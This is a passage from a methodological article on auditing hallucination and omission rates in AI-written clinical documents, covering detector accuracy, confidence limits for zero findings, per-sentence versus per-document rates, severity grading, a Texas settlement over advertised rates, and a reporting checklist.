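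A checker's overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. If a checker catches 18 of 20 altered drug names but only four of 20 changes of status, its overall rate is 55%, even though it catches 90% of the first kind of error and 20% of the second. Small tests also give imprecise rates. Catching 18 of 20 errors is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%, while catching 90 of 100 narrows the range to about 83% to 94%.

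As with reference checkers, a smaller share of flags will be correct in ordinary documents than in a test with planted errors, because ordinary documents contain fewer errors. By default, Ye and colleagues' software rewrites 40% of sentences to plant errors. If 40% of their test sentences contained errors, CuraView's overall results imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the correct sentences. At those rates, in 1,000 sentences with 20 errors, it would correctly flag about 17 sentences and wrongly flag about 126.

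A checker's cutoff for raising a flag may not carry over to other software either. Fox and colleagues built two list-based methods to find omissions, but their cutoffs did not work on notes from the commercial scribes, so the researchers advise resetting the cutoffs on error-free notes from the software in use.

Planted errors can also differ from the ones a model makes on its own, as the earlier experiment with deleted facts showed. CuraView's training data included 1,692 altered test results and only 188 invented facts, almost the reverse of the proportions it reported in the Meditron-7B summaries. An auditor who has confirmed some real errors should add them to the test set and plant more of the same kinds.

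The same set can test human reviewers if some of the flags they receive are false, such as a claim that the letter has the wrong dose when the dose is right. A reviewer who accepts the false flags is agreeing without checking. The clinicians' reviews in the scribe census could not rule out this kind of agreement.

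## Reporting a rate, and what a finding of zero shows

Awan and Raza report no confirmed clinical hallucination in their 135 letters to insurers. They used 45 scenarios, nine each in rheumatology, psychiatry, oncology, cardiology and orthopaedics, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one letter per scenario. Awan and Raza read five letters in detail, one per specialty: two by GPT-4o, two by Claude and one by Gemini. They compared every drug name, dose, clinical value and trial citation in those letters with the scenario, and everything matched. The only suspected hallucination, over citalopram, was a false alarm.

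### What supports the zero

A low rate is believable because the prompt supplied all the relevant clinical data, so the models mostly had to copy clinical facts rather than generate them.

Awan and Raza also set the temperature to 0, which makes the test easier to repeat. The setting is weak evidence that the models invent little, because temperature made no significant difference in Omar and colleagues' experiments with planted details. Each model wrote only one letter per scenario, so we can't tell from the study how much a second attempt would have differed.

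Awan and Raza do not describe how they checked the other 130 letters. The citalopram alarm came from Claude's letter for the first psychiatry scenario, one of the five letters they read by hand. The other two models' letters for this scenario almost certainly named escitalopram as well, because all three models got full marks for listing earlier treatments and nearly all their letters got full marks for drug names. The search should therefore have raised three alarms, but Awan and Raza report one. They may have counted the three as one, or they may have searched only the letters they read by hand.

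Checking many of the claims in the other 130 letters would have required an outside reference. In the full set, 68 letters cited a clinical trial, 60 mentioned approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and 39 argued that the treatment would save money. At least 63 of the letters that cited trials were not among the five read by hand. Awan and Raza describe checking only one citation, which was already in that letter's scenario. Also, 120 letters received full marks for addressing an insurer's rule that the models had never received. The finding of zero is therefore better evidence about drugs and doses than about trials or insurers' rules.

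The audit of the scores does not fill this gap, because it did not systematically look for inflated ones.

### How high the true rate could be

A sample with no errors is compatible with a range of true rates. Suppose every letter has the same chance *p* of containing a hallucination, and one letter's result does not affect another's. The chance that *n* letters contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

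```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For 135 letters, the limit is 2.2%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 samples of 135 letters would be clean. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer for samples of 30 or more, but it is too crude for very small samples.

The answer depends heavily on how many independent letters someone actually checked. The last column assumes that the check catches only 70% of the letters that contain a hallucination.

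| What counts as the sample | *n* | Upper limit | Upper limit if the check catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 135 letters, each checked and independent | 135 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The 45 scenarios | 45 | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| The five letters read by hand | 5 | 45% | 64% |

The three letters for each scenario are not independent, because all three models worked from the same facts. A confusing treatment history, for example, could cause errors in all three. If the letters for a scenario were always either all correct or all wrong, the 135 letters would provide only as much information as 45, and the limit would be 6.4%.

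The real figure probably lies between 2.2% and 6.4%, provided somebody checked every letter properly. The scribe census suggests the lower end, but letters to insurers may differ. A clinic that plans to use only one of the three models should use 6.4% whatever the census suggests, because each model wrote only 45 letters. Fox and colleagues' interval around their 31.3% was 27.6% to 35.3% when they treated notes as independent, and only slightly wider, at 27.0% to 35.6%, when they allowed for notes sharing a consultation.

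The last column divides each limit by 0.7 to allow for a check that catches only 70% of the letters with a hallucination. With such a check, a true rate of 3.1% would appear as 2.2%. The 70% is only an illustration, because Awan and Raza did not measure how many errors their check catches.

An auditor can estimate this share by planting errors or by having experts re-read claims the check has passed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a test of the second kind on software that answers questions about European heart guidelines. Experts re-read 100 of the 14,274 claims the checker had accepted and found five wrong. The sample contained extra claims that a second model had disputed, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or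 about 450 claims. None of the five errors was a fabrication, and two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

The 3.2% is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. To find the share of errors that a checker catches, the auditor also needs to know how many wrong claims it flagged. For example, if it had flagged 1,050 wrong claims and missed 450, it would have caught 70%. In the re-reading, 27.3% of the disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others, so a reviewer's time is best spent on the disputed claims.

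Published limits for a finding of zero can differ because some researchers use a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* tested chatbots' answers to parents of children with a bleeding disorder. GPT-5.3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had no hallucinations in 40 answers, with a reported interval of 0% to 8.8%. The one-sided limit for the same result is 7.2%. Gemini 3 Flash had two hallucinations in 40 answers, with an interval of 0.6% to 16.9%, and the researchers warn against ranking the models on so few events.

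That study also counted an answer as a hallucination only if a majority of reviewers agreed. Individual reviewers raised six flags, but only two answers met the rule. A count of zero under such a rule can hide flags from single reviewers, so a report should include both counts.

An auditor can also use the formula to work out in advance how many documents to check. To bring the upper limit below 5%, the check must find no errors in 59 independent documents. A limit below 2% requires 149 documents, and one below 1% requires 299. If the check catches only 70% of errors, the number needed for a limit below 1% rises to 427.

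These limits account only for chance variation in which documents were sampled. They assume that the sample resembles the documents a clinic will produce, and no formula can correct for scenarios that are tidier than real records.

### Percentages of what?

The same errors can produce very different percentages. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in their notes. If errors fall independently, the chance that a 25-sentence note contains at least one is:

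```
1 − (1 − 0.0147)^25 = 0.31
```

That is 31% of notes, or 35% at the study's average length of 29 sentences. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 real emergency visits. The two studies covered different documents and used different reviewers, but their results are much closer when both are counted per document (35% and 42%) than when the first is counted per sentence (1.47%). Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and some of that spread arises because some studies divide by sentences and others by documents.

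The conversion is only rough because errors tend to cluster in the same documents. The scribe census had 618 findings in 565 notes, or 1.09 per note. If these had been scattered at random, about two-thirds of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did, and the worst note had 18. Much of this clustering comes from duplicate findings. The findings represent an estimated 265 distinct errors, which would affect about 37% of notes if scattered at random.

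Hallucination and omission rates usually have different denominators as well. Asgari and colleagues' omission rate of 3.45% is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes. Omissions therefore look a little over twice as common as hallucinations when the two percentages are compared, although there were nine times as many (1,712 versus 191). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* quotes both percentages after mentioning only the 12,999 note sentences, so a reader could easily assume that both are shares of those sentences.

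An audit should report the share of documents with at least one hallucination and the share of claims that are hallucinations, with the counts used to calculate both. A doctor about to sign a letter needs the first figure. The second is better for comparing documents of different lengths.

### Rates from hospital records

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues of Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records across a seven-hospital system. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into small units of content. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations.

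That is about seven flags per summary. Even if half were false alarms, few summaries would be free of errors unless the errors were heavily concentrated in some of them.

Yesil Science overstates its evidence when it concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts, because software raised the flags and the test of that software was small. The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. If the same share of disagreements held throughout, the true rate could range from about 9%, if all of them were false alarms, to about 15%, if all were missed errors. The 295 units also came from only five summaries, which may not represent the other 671. If 12% of the units were hallucinations, a program that never flagged anything would still agree with the physicians on 88% of them.

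On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes, and a claim absent from those notes can still be supported elsewhere in the record. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the detector searched all the notes or only those the tool had used.

The researchers also had the tool regenerate some summaries, and the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. An audit of one version therefore may not apply to the version a doctor sees after regenerating the summary.

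Stanford (2026) describes a smaller trial at Stanford, in which 11 physicians in a 24-bed hospital unit received AI-written drafts of discharge summaries every morning for ten weeks, starting in August 2025. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while made-up content was rare (2%). As with the Ontario figures, the 2% is not the whole hallucination rate, because that category leaves out the factual mistakes.

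The model could not have included some of the missing information, because it either concerned events that happened after the software wrote the draft overnight or was in laboratory or pathology data stored outside the clinical notes. An auditor should record such cases as gaps in the source data.

These rates are easier to judge when compared with rates for human writing. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The 11-point gap is more informative than the 31% alone, because reviewers who find hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes are probably applying quite a demanding standard.

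### Severity and omissions

Kornblith's reviewers scored each error for potential harm from 0 to 7. The mean was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. The low mean suggests that a typical error has little potential for harm, but it would have been almost the same if one of those three errors had been fatal.

Some auditors combine severity and frequency in a weighted score, but the result then depends on the weights. Suppose program A makes 20 minor errors and one major error in 100 letters, while program B makes four of each. If a major error counts as five minor ones, A scores 25 and B scores 24. If it counts as ten, A scores 30 and B scores 44. Reporting the number of errors in each grade is clearer and lets readers apply their own weights.

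The grades are also uncertain. In the scribe census, 476 of the 617 graded findings were "critical", meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care. This share is high partly because earlier stages of the review had removed less important errors. When a physician regraded 20 findings, 16 grades stayed the same and four went up, but a second clinician's grades tended to be lower.

Severity can differ by type of error. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations from a Japanese hospital, classified by Asgari and colleagues' categories. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 contextual errors. With only six fabrications, the true share of major ones could range from about 44% to 97%.

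In Asgari and colleagues' study, omissions were less likely than hallucinations to be major, but they were so much more common that the totals come to about 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. A report that covered only hallucinations would leave out more than three-quarters of these major errors.

Omission rates depend on the search method even more than hallucination rates do. *OmitEHR* (2026) compares two automated methods on the same 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions that each method proposed for each summary. With the OmitEHR method, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. With the other method, which uses a language model as a judge, they did so in only 12. The result also depends on whether one or both clinicians must accept a proposed omission. At least one clinician accepted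 141 of OmitEHR's 250 proposals, but both accepted only 71.

### A disputed rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries inside hospital record systems. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). These two limits are equal. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries.

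The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken the state's consumer protection law. The two sides settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, which they filed for court approval in late August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement's main requirement is that Pieces must clearly disclose what its advertised metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

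Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the agreement would last five years but could end after one. The settlement did not establish the true rate, so it is not evidence that the software hallucinated often.

Supporting a claimed rate below 1 per 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent checks even if reviewers find no errors, or about 428,000 if they catch only 70% of errors. Pieces had produced enough summaries for this, but someone would have had to check that many of them.

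A buyer would also need to know what the 100,000 refers to. If it means summaries, fewer than 54 of 5.4 million summaries would contain a severe hallucination. If it means sentences and each summary has 20, nearly 1,080 sentences could contain one. "Severe" and "critical" also need definitions, because a narrow definition can produce a tiny rate for software that makes many other errors.

### What an audit report should state

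Khoruzhaya and colleagues reviewed 216 studies and found that 211 cited no reporting standard. Their 24-item checklist includes confidence intervals, a justified sample size, and both the frequency of hallucinations and their clinical effect. As they describe the items, none specifically requires researchers to state the denominator of a hallucination rate. They had not yet tried the checklist on published papers.

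For an audit of generated clinical documents, the report should state:

- the number and type of documents, how the auditor chose them, and how many came from the same patient or scenario
- the software and model version, the prompt and settings, the dates, and the number of attempts per document
- what source data the model received, and what the reviewers compared the documents with
- the definition of a hallucination, including the treatment of reasonable inferences, outside facts and repeated errors
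- which kinds of claim the reviewers checked and which they left out, such as billing codes or insurers' rules
- how many documents a person read in full, how many only software checked, and how anyone chose the documents for reading
- the reviewers' qualifications, exact instructions, agreement on disputed claims and ties to the vendor
- the share of planted errors that the check caught, and the errors found by re-reading a random sample of passed claims
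- the number of hallucinations, claims and documents, with the rate per claim and the share of documents affected
- a 95% confidence interval that allows for related documents, or an upper limit if the count is zero
- the number of errors at each level of severity, with the definitions
- omissions as a separate count, with the list of facts that the reviewers looked for
- the number of claims that remain unresolved
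- the result of the same check on documents written by people, if anyone has run it
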